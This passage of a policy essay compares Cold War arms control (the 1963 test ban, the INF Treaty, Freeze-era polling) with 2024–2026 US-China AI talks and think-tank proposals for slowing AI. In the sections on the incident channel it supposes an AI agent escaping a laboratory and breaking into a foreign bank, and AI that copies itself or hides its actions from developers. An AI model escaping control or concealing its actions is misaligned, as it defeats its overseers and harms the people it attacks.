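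These tests occasionally broke the treaty, when radioactive gas leaked out of the ground and drifted across borders. American officials privately noted Soviet "technical violations", but the superpowers had a gentlemen's agreement not to criticise each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Neither side could have gained anything by leaking radiation, so both could overlook it. These violations neither wrecked the treaty nor gave either side an advantage, although supporters of premise 2 tend to assume that any violation would do one or the other.

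The anti-nuclear movement weakened after the treaty. SANE and CND had won support largely because people were afraid of radioactive milk, and that fear faded once the tests went underground. Vietnam also gave American campaigners a more urgent cause, so the treaty was only partly responsible. But it had removed the danger the public noticed most while leaving the arsenals alone, and no comparable movement appeared for more than 15 years.

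### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and now Anthropic's head of national security, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides published separate accounts and announced no agreement. They held no second round while Biden was president.

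Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed in a single sentence that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries. The presidents reached this agreement even though China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

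Nobody can verify the promise. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether software or a general would give the order to fire. Verification matters less here because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither side gave up anything it wanted. The sentence also has a large gap: it doesn't cover AI that only gives advice. If a computer reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, he formally controls the decision but may have little to go on except that report.

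### Three summits in 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took charge of AI on the American side. In early September he stated premise 1 publicly: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Twelve days later he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI.

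Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had adopted, while the Chinese list used "AI".

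Neither announcement limits what anybody may build. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side must tell the other. The Chinese list leaves out who will staff the channel.

Still, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American computers and might retaliate, unless somebody in Washington could quickly explain what had happened. Bessent similarly said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. But the 1963 hotline connected two governments that controlled their own missiles, whereas an American president would probably learn about an escaped AI from the company that had lost it, which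 would have reasons to keep quiet.

A crisis line also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so both governments evidently know that their existing arrangements are inadequate.

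They also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 28 September, three days after the state visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

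The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows him describing the deal in two ways. At one point he said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major operation should begin without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

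China's published accounts of the meeting confirm neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. This was not a new concession to Trump, since Xi had said much the same in a speech earlier in the year. The fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump hoped to cooperate on "super intelligence", but it doesn't mention military decisions either. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. Until Beijing confirms it, the narrower Lima sentence of 2024 is the firmer commitment.

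| Agreement | What the two sides agreed | Do both confirm it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct link between the governments | Yes, in a signed document | Any duty to use it |
| Test ban, August 1963 | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Yes, in a ratified treaty | Limits on underground tests and on arsenals |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in separate summaries | Verification, and rules for AI that gives advice |
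| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in separate announcements | A definition of an incident, a duty to report one, and any limit on development |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Only the United States, through Bessent | A published text, a definition of "major", and verification |

The table shows that rivals do sometimes agree, but the AI talks have not yet produced an equivalent of the 1963 test ban. That treaty made both sides stop something they had been doing on a huge scale. None of the AI agreements has done that, though the incident channel resembles the hotline.

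The talks did not interrupt the competition either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. He may well be right, because neither side has to slow down to honour it.

### Using the dialogue to prepare a slowdown

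Two American think tanks want the governments to attempt more. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), written before the September meetings, argues that the two countries can discuss a slowdown without trusting each other. They only need to understand what would happen if somebody lost control of a frontier model. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and it probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than it fears its own companies, which it can control better. So it has a selfish reason to ask what Washington is doing about the risk.

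The Center proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", serious enough to justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a statement from both presidents about the danger of losing control.

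The governments agreed to the first, at least on paper. They also agreed to a dialogue and set a date for it, but did not announce that it would discuss pacing. China's list of outcomes has nothing matching the other three.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from the Chinese side. Before the talks, China Central Television published a post that analysts read as a statement of Beijing's conditions. It said the two countries should first distinguish real threats from mere technological competition, and that any rules Washington proposed should bind American companies too. The Center thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since American companies already face state investigations and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. The first is much harder to meet, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is both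 a security threat and a commercial success, and each government will be tempted to call its rival's models threats and its own mere competition.

The proposal to publish safety research is unusual because it could work even if only one side did it. If American laboratories shared a better method for controlling AI and China shared nothing, Chinese models might still become safer, which would benefit Americans too. The Center limits the proposal to research on control because it does not want to give away methods that make models more capable. The two kinds of research are not always easy to separate, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

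IFP, the think tank that wants to build a verifiable data centre, suggests that the two governments draft common guidelines for managing the risks of AI that does AI research. It notes that companies from both countries signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. It also suggests that officials begin discussing which verification tools they might use, and whether each country or a third party should do the checking.

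IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move its chips and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP says progress under such a scheme might still be much faster than it is today, so the scheme would be far from a pause. Its advantage is that officials could prepare now but wait to decide until they know more about the risk.

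But IFP also wants Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, which it thinks could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time and more leverage in negotiations. For Beijing, this has the same drawback as Amodei's plan, because China would enter the slowdown further behind. Chinese officials might still take part, since drafting guidelines commits them to very little, but they would have good reason to be wary of the next step.

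### First step or substitute?

People who welcome small agreements can point to what followed the test ban. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, signed a treaty against their spread in 1968, and limited their long-range missiles in 1972. They verified the missile limits on the same principle as in 1963, with each side using its own satellites to check the other. In this view, governments learn to negotiate by settling easy questions first. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a modest version of this view. The September summit produced no breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

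Sceptics can point out that the 1963 treaty did not end nuclear testing or stop arsenals from growing. In it, the three governments said they would seek an end to all nuclear tests, but they set no deadline, and their weapons laboratories now had a large underground programme to protect. Countries did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The world's nuclear stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986. On this reading, the partial ban let politicians claim success and gave the public a reason to stop asking for more.

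Both accounts are partly true of 1963. The treaty may have made some later agreements easier and a complete test ban harder. The AI talks are less likely to quiet a movement as the treaty did. Parents in 1963 could see that the tests had moved underground and that the milk was getting safer, but talks between officials do not remove anything AI campaigners fear. The talks could still substitute for restraint inside government, where officials facing calls for a slowdown can now reply that talks are under way.

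The incident channel is the best candidate for a first step, because the governments can't run it properly without deciding what counts as an incident. They would have to agree, for example, on whether to report an AI that copies itself to outside computers or hides its actions from its developers. A list of reportable events would be a good start on deciding which events are serious enough to stop for. But the governments may never write one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

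As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still had tariff cuts to settle, and the United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

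## Did protest work only once Moscow changed?

Washington and Moscow eventually made a much larger agreement than a hotline or a partial test ban. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the SS-20s, the Pershing IIs and the American cruise missiles in Europe, the weapons European campaigners most wanted removed.

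The dates make it hard to credit campaigners with the treaty. Protest in Western Europe and the United States peaked between 1981 and 1983 but did not stop NATO from deploying its missiles. When the missiles began to arrive in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks, and the demonstrations shrank. The treaty came four years later, after Gorbachev had taken power in March 1985. If the treaty depended entirely on him, campaigners against an AI race may be waiting for a change in Beijing that they cannot bring about.

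### What Gorbachev gave up

| Soviet step | What Moscow gave up | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, August 1985 to February 1987 | More than 18 months of nuclear tests | Kept testing |
| Geneva summit statement, November 1985 | Nothing material | Agreed to the same words |
| Separating the INF talks from missile defence, February 1987 | Its main lever against American missile defence | Pressed ahead with a separate INF treaty |
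| Including the Oka missile, April 1987 | 239 new missiles | Dropped its claim to build a matching missile |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | 1,846 missiles, and much of the secrecy around them | Gave up 846 missiles and admitted Soviet inspectors |

In a moratorium declaration it circulated at the United Nations, the Soviet government promised to stop all nuclear explosions starting on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January, or longer if the United States stopped too. The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, had been urging a halt from that date. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, Moscow replied to the group in April, but the group's deputy director, a retired admiral, called the reply's wording "troublesome" because it left unclear whether the Soviet Union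 would stop alone.

Washington refused to join the moratorium. The American physicist Frank von Hippel (2013), who worked with Gorbachev's scientific advisers, recalls administration officials saying that Moscow had stopped testing only after fitting a new generation of warheads to its missiles, that the United States still had to test its own, and that nobody could verify a moratorium. The complaint about timing was reasonable, although Kennedy's promise in 1963 had also followed a long series of tests.

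Charles Osgood's plan for moving first called for answering a concession with a concession and a refusal with a refusal. By that rule, Gorbachev should have resumed testing in January 1986, but he kept extending his moratorium while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. When he extended it to the end of 1986, the State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in American interests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, he had twice used television speeches to reassure Soviet citizens who feared that stopping alone was unsafe, and the decision was probably controversial inside the leadership too.

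Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, so its moratorium failed as a bargain. It probably had more effect on Congress. The House voted for limits on American tests in 1986, and in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Congress attached a moratorium on American tests to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush decided not to veto.

The Geneva summit of November 1985 produced no major treaty, and few people saw it as a breakthrough at the time, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Its best-known result was the leaders' joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had first used that sentence in April 1982, a month after senators introduced the Freeze resolution, and had told protesters in the same radio address that he was with them. The statement did not require either side to give up any missiles. But in 1983 the KGB had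 feared that Washington was preparing a surprise attack, so it was useful for Soviet leaders to hear an American president say that nobody could win a nuclear war.

The missile talks then stalled over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but only as part of a package that also restricted SDI. Reagan refused. In February 1987, Gorbachev "untied the package" and offered a separate treaty on the missiles.

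The treaty's terms were very unequal. Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, and the gap in warheads was larger still because each SS-20 carried three. The Oka missile was the Soviet army's most painful loss, because it was new and its tested range was only 400 kilometres, well below the treaty's lower limit. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton describe how Gorbachev conceded it while his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, was out of the room. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". He lost his job weeks later, after a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square.

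Moscow was willing to accept more inspection than Washington wanted. American negotiators had proposed inspections at any time and place, and were surprised when the Soviet side accepted, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The final treaty provided for narrower inspections but still put permanent monitors outside a missile factory in each country.

### Did Western strength force the concessions?

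"We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," Bush said in 1992. He thought peace through strength had worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has taken a similar view, according to Wittner, who argues against both men in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. If Bush and Gaddis are right, Soviet leaders should have begun making concessions once NATO's missiles arrived, mainly to get those missiles removed.

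Much of the record fits this view. In *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) argue that Moscow spent the first two years of talks hoping that Western protesters would stop the deployment of new American missiles. When the protesters failed, Moscow dropped its demands one by one, including compensation for British and French missiles. By the end of 1984 it had begun to signal that it wanted new talks, and it agreed to them in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office. Gorbachev himself called the American Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Without them, the United States would have had little to trade for the Soviet SS-20s.

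Knopf raises the best-known objection in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* (2004). Gorbachev was the fourth Soviet leader to face Reagan, and if pressure alone had been enough, one of the other three should have yielded. Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov responded with harsh words and a higher state of alert. The timing weakens this comparison, because Brezhnev died a year before the missiles arrived and Andropov about three months after. Of the three, only Konstantin Chernenko faced them for long. His government returned to the talks but made none of the large concessions that Gorbachev later made.

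The missiles in Europe are also better evidence for the strength explanation than Reagan's wider build-up. The Soviet Union never raised its military spending to match his, according to Knopf, so the build-up did not bankrupt it. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration had wanted. American weakness in land-based missiles encouraged a deal. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later said that the United States could not keep up with Moscow in these weapons, which he saw as a strong argument for negotiating.

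*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes a different case for American power. It argues that START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, followed Washington's idea of stability rather than balancing it with Moscow's, and that American negotiators used the talks to tip the nuclear balance in their favor. If this account is right, arms control eventually helped to lock in an American advantage, although Reagan had warned that a freeze would lock in a Soviet one.

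### Did Moscow change for its own reasons?

If change inside the Soviet Union produced the treaty, we would expect Soviet leaders to have made concessions that American missiles did not force. The long test moratorium and the offers on inspection both fit this prediction well.

Some of the change in Moscow began before either Gorbachev or Reagan took office. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance through Europe at 150 kilometres a day. Studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation. By the mid-1970s the planners had realised that a nuclear war would destroy their advantage in tanks and troops, but they kept writing plans that ended in victory because communist doctrine still required it. At about the same time,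 Team B was telling Washington that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war.

Akhromeyev's officers drafted the plan that Gorbachev announced in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. They seem to have expected Washington to refuse, and if it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its larger conventional army. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and so did Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it would be hard to explain turning it down. Most of Reagan's officials and allies were appalled, and in his reply he took up only the part about intermediate-range missiles.

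The economy gave Gorbachev a strong motive. He wanted to spend less on weapons and thought he could not reform the country during a confrontation. But the economy had been in trouble under his predecessors too, and it cannot explain why he chose to disarm instead of cutting consumption or carrying on as before. He also came to the subject with few fixed opinions, so he had to get his ideas from elsewhere. Zubok notes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that he first dealt with nuclear issues only a few years before he became leader.

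### Where the zero option came from

If protest mattered, its influence should be visible in the treaty's terms and in the decisions of people who disliked the protests. The clearest example is the zero option, Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the new American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. The treaty followed that offer closely.

In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner traces the zero option to Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who was in no hurry for an agreement. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, objected that Moscow could not possibly accept it. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, worried that Moscow might, which would have meant giving up the missiles. An arms-control official later said the government had chosen the zero option to ensure that the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Perle and others denied this, but they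 agreed with Reagan that the demonstrations in Europe were a reason for making the offer. On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told END's Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners.

Burt was chuckling when he said it, and West German Social Democrats had also discussed a zero solution. Still, the administration had adopted its critics' demand to defeat them. Six years later, when Moscow was willing to accept, it could not easily back out. Shultz thought that rejecting zero after defending it for so long would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher admitted that she had always disliked the zero option and had supported it hoping Moscow would never accept.

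Protest also helped bring Reagan into negotiations. He agreed in May 1981 to pursue talks alongside deployment after the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, told him that European voters required it. In 1982 his chief negotiator, Paul Nitze, was worried enough about European opinion to exceed his instructions. On a walk in the woods near Geneva, he and his Soviet counterpart sketched a deal under which each side would have 75 launchers in Europe and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the protests had little effect on the course of the negotiations. That is fair for the years before 1984, but the protests had much more effect on what Washington had said it would accept.

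West Germany is harder to judge. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed one of the last obstacles to the treaty by agreeing to give up 72 old Pershing IA missiles, which he had called non-negotiable only months before. In *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, Gassert argues that Kohl was giving in to voters as well as foreign governments. In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans told pollsters they felt threatened by the East, but four years later 63 per cent said they did not. Activists were planning to blockade missile depots in the autumn of 1987 if Kohl held out.

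The historian Jeffrey Herf credits this change of mood mainly to Gorbachev, while Wittner calls it a late victory for the peace movement. The polls can't separate the two explanations, because Gorbachev's charm and the movement's arguments influenced the same people at the same time. But the timing favours Herf, because most West Germans had accepted NATO's missiles in 1983, after years of protest, and changed their minds after Moscow did.

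### Gorbachev's foreign advisers

In 1983, soon after Reagan announced SDI, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American physicists had changed their minds about missile defences. In the 1960s, the Americans had persuaded their Soviet colleagues that such defences were futile, because an attacker could defeat them cheaply, and dangerous, because they would provoke a bigger arms race. The Americans had not changed their minds, and von Hippel, the federation's chairman, was in Moscow by November.

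The committee's chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, turned out to be one of Gorbachev's advisers. In 1984 its experts recommended that Moscow respond to SDI with cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, instead of building a shield of its own. Gorbachev told Time in September 1985 that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years he phased out most of the Soviet programmes. Velikhov also arranged for American seismologists to work in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel reports that when the Politburo objected and Gorbachev wondered whether to stop them, Velikhov replied that they had already arrived.

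Von Hippel was involved himself and heard that story from Velikhov, so he may overrate the scientists' importance. Their advice was also slow to affect the negotiations. Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI, but he let SDI block a missile treaty for almost another year. In early 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, publicly urged him to stop linking the treaty to SDI, and one historian credits that speech with his decision to do so.

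Soviet documents suggest another explanation. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev a memorandum in which he said little about whether SDI would work. He argued that Reagan had been weakened by scandal and would soon be out of office, so Moscow needed to make a bold offer quickly. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, and that a new initiative would offset the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the offer would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world", according to notes that Wittner quotes. An American who worked on the talks recalled in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) that he had expected something like this, because holding up a missile treaty over SDI would do Moscow too much political harm.

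This is an important qualification to premise 4. Gorbachev wanted the goodwill of Western voters, so they could press him to disarm even though Soviet voters could not. Brezhnev had wanted Western goodwill too, but mainly to stop NATO's missiles without giving up his own.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista traces contacts between Soviet and foreign scientists and doctors from Khrushchev's time into the 1990s. He finds that these contacts mattered a good deal, but unevenly, because very few people in a highly centralised state can get an idea to the leader, though a leader who likes it can turn it into policy almost at once. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen made a similar argument in the 1990s. Western arms-control experts, European Social Democrats and Soviet researchers had exchanged ideas about common security for years, but those ideas changed policy only where their supporters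 had access to policymakers. They had that access in Moscow under Gorbachev but mostly lacked it in Washington under Reagan.

### An opening and a demand

Knopf concludes that strength, protest and new leadership all contributed. He draws on studies of many international crises, in which threats alone usually failed and combining firmness with a willingness to cooperate worked best. He thinks protesters pushed Reagan towards that combination without intending to, since most of them wanted less firmness. He also speculates that the Politburo might have hesitated to choose a reformer if Washington had seemed determined to destroy the Soviet Union.

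The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that movements can help turn a diplomatic opening into an agreement but do not create the opening. In 1985 Gorbachev offered to stop nuclear tests, which campaigners had wanted since the 1950s. In 1987 he offered to remove the missiles from Europe, which they had wanted since 1980. Washington refused the first offer and accepted the second, largely because removing the missiles was already official American policy and ending tests was not. Campaigners had helped to make removal American policy in 1981, when Moscow was certain to reject it.

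The Freeze never became American policy, and nobody negotiated one, but the campaign left an organisation behind. A Freeze activist told the broadcaster WGBH of counting more than 7,000 local peace groups for a 1988 directory, up from a few hundred in the late 1970s. By then, though, the movement was much less visible, and Gorbachev was doing more than the groups to keep disarmament in the news.

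### What would a similar change look like for AI?

Gorbachev's words became convincing when he backed them with concessions. For Beijing, a comparable step might be to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre, or to pause one kind of training and invite Washington to follow. It could also separate two linked issues, as Gorbachev did, by agreeing to discuss a slowdown while American chip controls remain in place. Washington could take a similar step by setting binding limits on how fast its own companies develop AI, or by offering to relax some chip controls in return for verified restraint.

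Xi Jinping has called AI's risks unprecedented and said that people must keep the technology under control, but his statements are not a change of this kind because they commit China to nothing that a rival could check. They resemble the Geneva statement more than the moratorium. They could still reflect real concern. In January 1977 Brezhnev said in a speech at Tula that the Soviet Union was not seeking military superiority. Most American officials and experts ignored him, although his own war planners had by then lost faith in winning a nuclear war. He also kept deploying SS-20s, and foreigners had no good way to tell whether the speech or the deployments reflected Soviet intentions.

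Washington has not changed either. Amodei's call for a slowdown marked a change of position at one company, and President Trump still calls the danger a hoax. Presidents can change their positions, though. Reagan said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate the Freeze campaign, but in January 1984 he said he wanted a zero option for all nuclear arms. He had private doubts about nuclear weapons long before he acted on them, and Trump is not known to have similar doubts about AI.

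Campaigners can try to get a specific, conditional offer to China into American policy before China's leaders are ready to accept it, even if some of the officials who agree to the offer expect China to refuse. Campaigners cannot choose those leaders or decide what they believe.

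## What polls show when the adversary is mentioned

Campaigners need voters' support to make an offer to the rival official policy, and politicians use the adversary argument largely to turn those voters against restraint. It is hard to tell from polls whether this works, because the results depend heavily on what pollsters say about the rival. Someone can sensibly want both countries to stop, refuse to stop alone, and refuse a mutual halt if the rival might cheat, so pollsters can't learn a person's view on all three by asking about only one.

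### The test ban

In 1955 and 1956 the National Opinion Research Center, an American survey organisation, asked people whether the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs. Eighty per cent said no and 15 per cent said yes. It then asked those who had said no whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop, and 62 per cent said it would.

Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a thesis on public opinion and arms control, combined the two answers. Of the 80 per cent who wanted to keep testing, 62 per cent would have stopped if Russia did, which is about half the public. If the 15 per cent who would have stopped anyway also supported a treaty, 65 per cent favoured a mutual ban. A newspaper could have used the same interviews to report either that Americans opposed a halt by more than five to one or that they supported one by about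 two to one.

Gallup got similar results by asking the two questions a year apart. In April 1957 it asked whether the United States should agree to stop nuclear tests if all other nations, including Russia, did so, and 64 per cent said yes. In April 1958 it asked whether the United States should stop, without mentioning Russia, and 28 per cent said yes. Most people seem to have assumed that the United States would be stopping alone, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that Americans had turned against a mutual ban. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a campaign document from the 1990s, puts both figures on one chart of support for a test ban and treats the second as an exception to four decades of strong support.

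Graham reviewed 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites, and found the same pattern throughout. Support for a mutual ban averaged 67 per cent, while an average of 60 per cent wanted American tests to continue. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich often described the public as contradictory on such subjects. Graham thinks people were consistent and experts misread them by treating two questions as one.

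People wanted an agreement even though they distrusted Moscow. In a Minnesota poll in July 1957, 80 per cent said they could not count on Russia to keep one. A survey that the pollster Louis Harris published on 8 July 1963, a week before the Moscow negotiations began, helps to explain why people still wanted one. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47 per cent of the public approved of a ban without conditions, and another 26 per cent approved only on terms such as inspection or Russia keeping its word. Of the 17 per cent who were opposed, nearly all said that Russia would break the agreement. So the fear of cheating made many people's support conditional but turned fairly few against a ban. Harris had been President Kennedy's pollster, and the Democratic National Committee reprinted the survey, but its results resemble Gallup's.

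The Soviet return to testing in September 1961 had a much larger effect on Americans' support for testing by their own country. In March 1960, during the moratorium, 51 per cent of Minnesotans thought it would be a poor idea for the United States to resume testing that year, and 28 per cent thought it would be a good one. After both countries had resumed, 89 per cent approved of the American decision. Some of the change came before the Soviet tests, since Graham found majorities for renewed testing in the first half of 1961, when the talks were making no progress. In Iowa, support for American tests in the atmosphere then rose further, from 55 per cent in November 1961 to 61 per cent in April 1962, while opposition fell from 32 to 23 per cent.

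In July 1963 a Harris poll found that 73 per cent favoured a test ban and 82 per cent backed Kennedy's decision to test when the Russians did. Most Americans evidently wanted the United States to do whatever Moscow did. On that reading, the Soviet return to testing in 1961 discredited one-sided restraint but left support for a treaty intact.

### The Freeze

In 1982 CBS News and The New York Times tested the adversary argument by asking Americans about a nuclear freeze on different terms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), 72 per cent supported freezing American and Soviet arsenals at their existing levels, but only 30 per cent would support a freeze that gave the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength.

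That 42-point drop explains why the argument over parity mattered so much. President Reagan said that Moscow was already ahead, and anybody who believed him would have thought that a freeze at existing levels would preserve a Soviet advantage. He only had to persuade people that this freeze would be unequal, not that a mutual halt was wrong.

The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the Freeze, argued in November 1982 that two decades of surveys showed Americans consistently rejecting any agreement that would leave their country inferior or rely on Soviet good faith. It said many voters had used the ballot to express a general hope because they could only answer yes or no. *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, an earlier article on Phyllis Schlafly's website, made a similar complaint about a Harris poll in which Americans supported an end to all nuclear tests by 74 per cent to 17. It argued that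 the result would have been very different if Harris had asked about a ban that stopped American tests but not Soviet ones. That is almost certainly true, but no such ban was on offer, and a pollster can make any agreement unpopular by describing it as one the rival will break.

In May 1983 Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person in 300 communities, asking about a mutual freeze, a unilateral freeze and verification. The National Association of Evangelicals paid for the poll and had taken no position on the Freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 60 per cent of evangelicals and 75 per cent of everybody else favoured an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries. Evangelicals made up 17 per cent of the sample, so overall support was about 72 per cent, the same as a year earlier. Only 22 per cent of the general public would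 have supported a freeze by the United States alone.

But about three-quarters of both groups did not believe that Moscow would accept on-site inspection. A Gallup consultant concluded that evangelicals were endorsing a freeze they did not expect to see. That is a reason not to read too much into the 72 per cent. It also suggests that evidence of Soviet willingness would have mattered. Gallup was able to ask about such evidence in April 1986, when Moscow had stopped its nuclear tests for eight months. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reports that 56 per cent of Americans wanted to join the moratorium for as long as it lasted, and 35 per cent did not. That was a clear majority against the president's policy, but smaller than the majorities for a mutual freeze or test ban. The 47 per cent who thought that losing nuclear strength was the greater risk of war were less willing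 to join than the 39 per cent who worried more about the arms race.

Some Americans apparently believed the charge that campaigners were serving Moscow but still supported a freeze. In a poll that Yankelovich's firm carried out for TIME after the referendums of November 1982, 39 per cent agreed that foreign communists had "duped" the leaders of the Freeze. TIME called the charge totally unsupported. If support for a freeze was still around 72 per cent, at least one American in ten must have held both views, since the two figures add up to 111.

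### Slowing AI, with and without China

Large majorities of Americans want AI to develop more slowly when pollsters do not mention China. In May 2025 the Harris Poll and Axios asked whether companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs, or quickly and accept some mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent chose slowly and 23 per cent quickly. A year later, 71 per cent told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

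These results are very different from Gallup's in 1958, when a question that did not mention Russia drew little support for stopping tests. This is partly because slowing down is milder than stopping, and because the Harris Poll asked about companies, which people may distrust more than their own armed forces. But it also seems that Americans in the 1950s thought of Russia without prompting, while Americans today do not automatically think of China when asked about AI.

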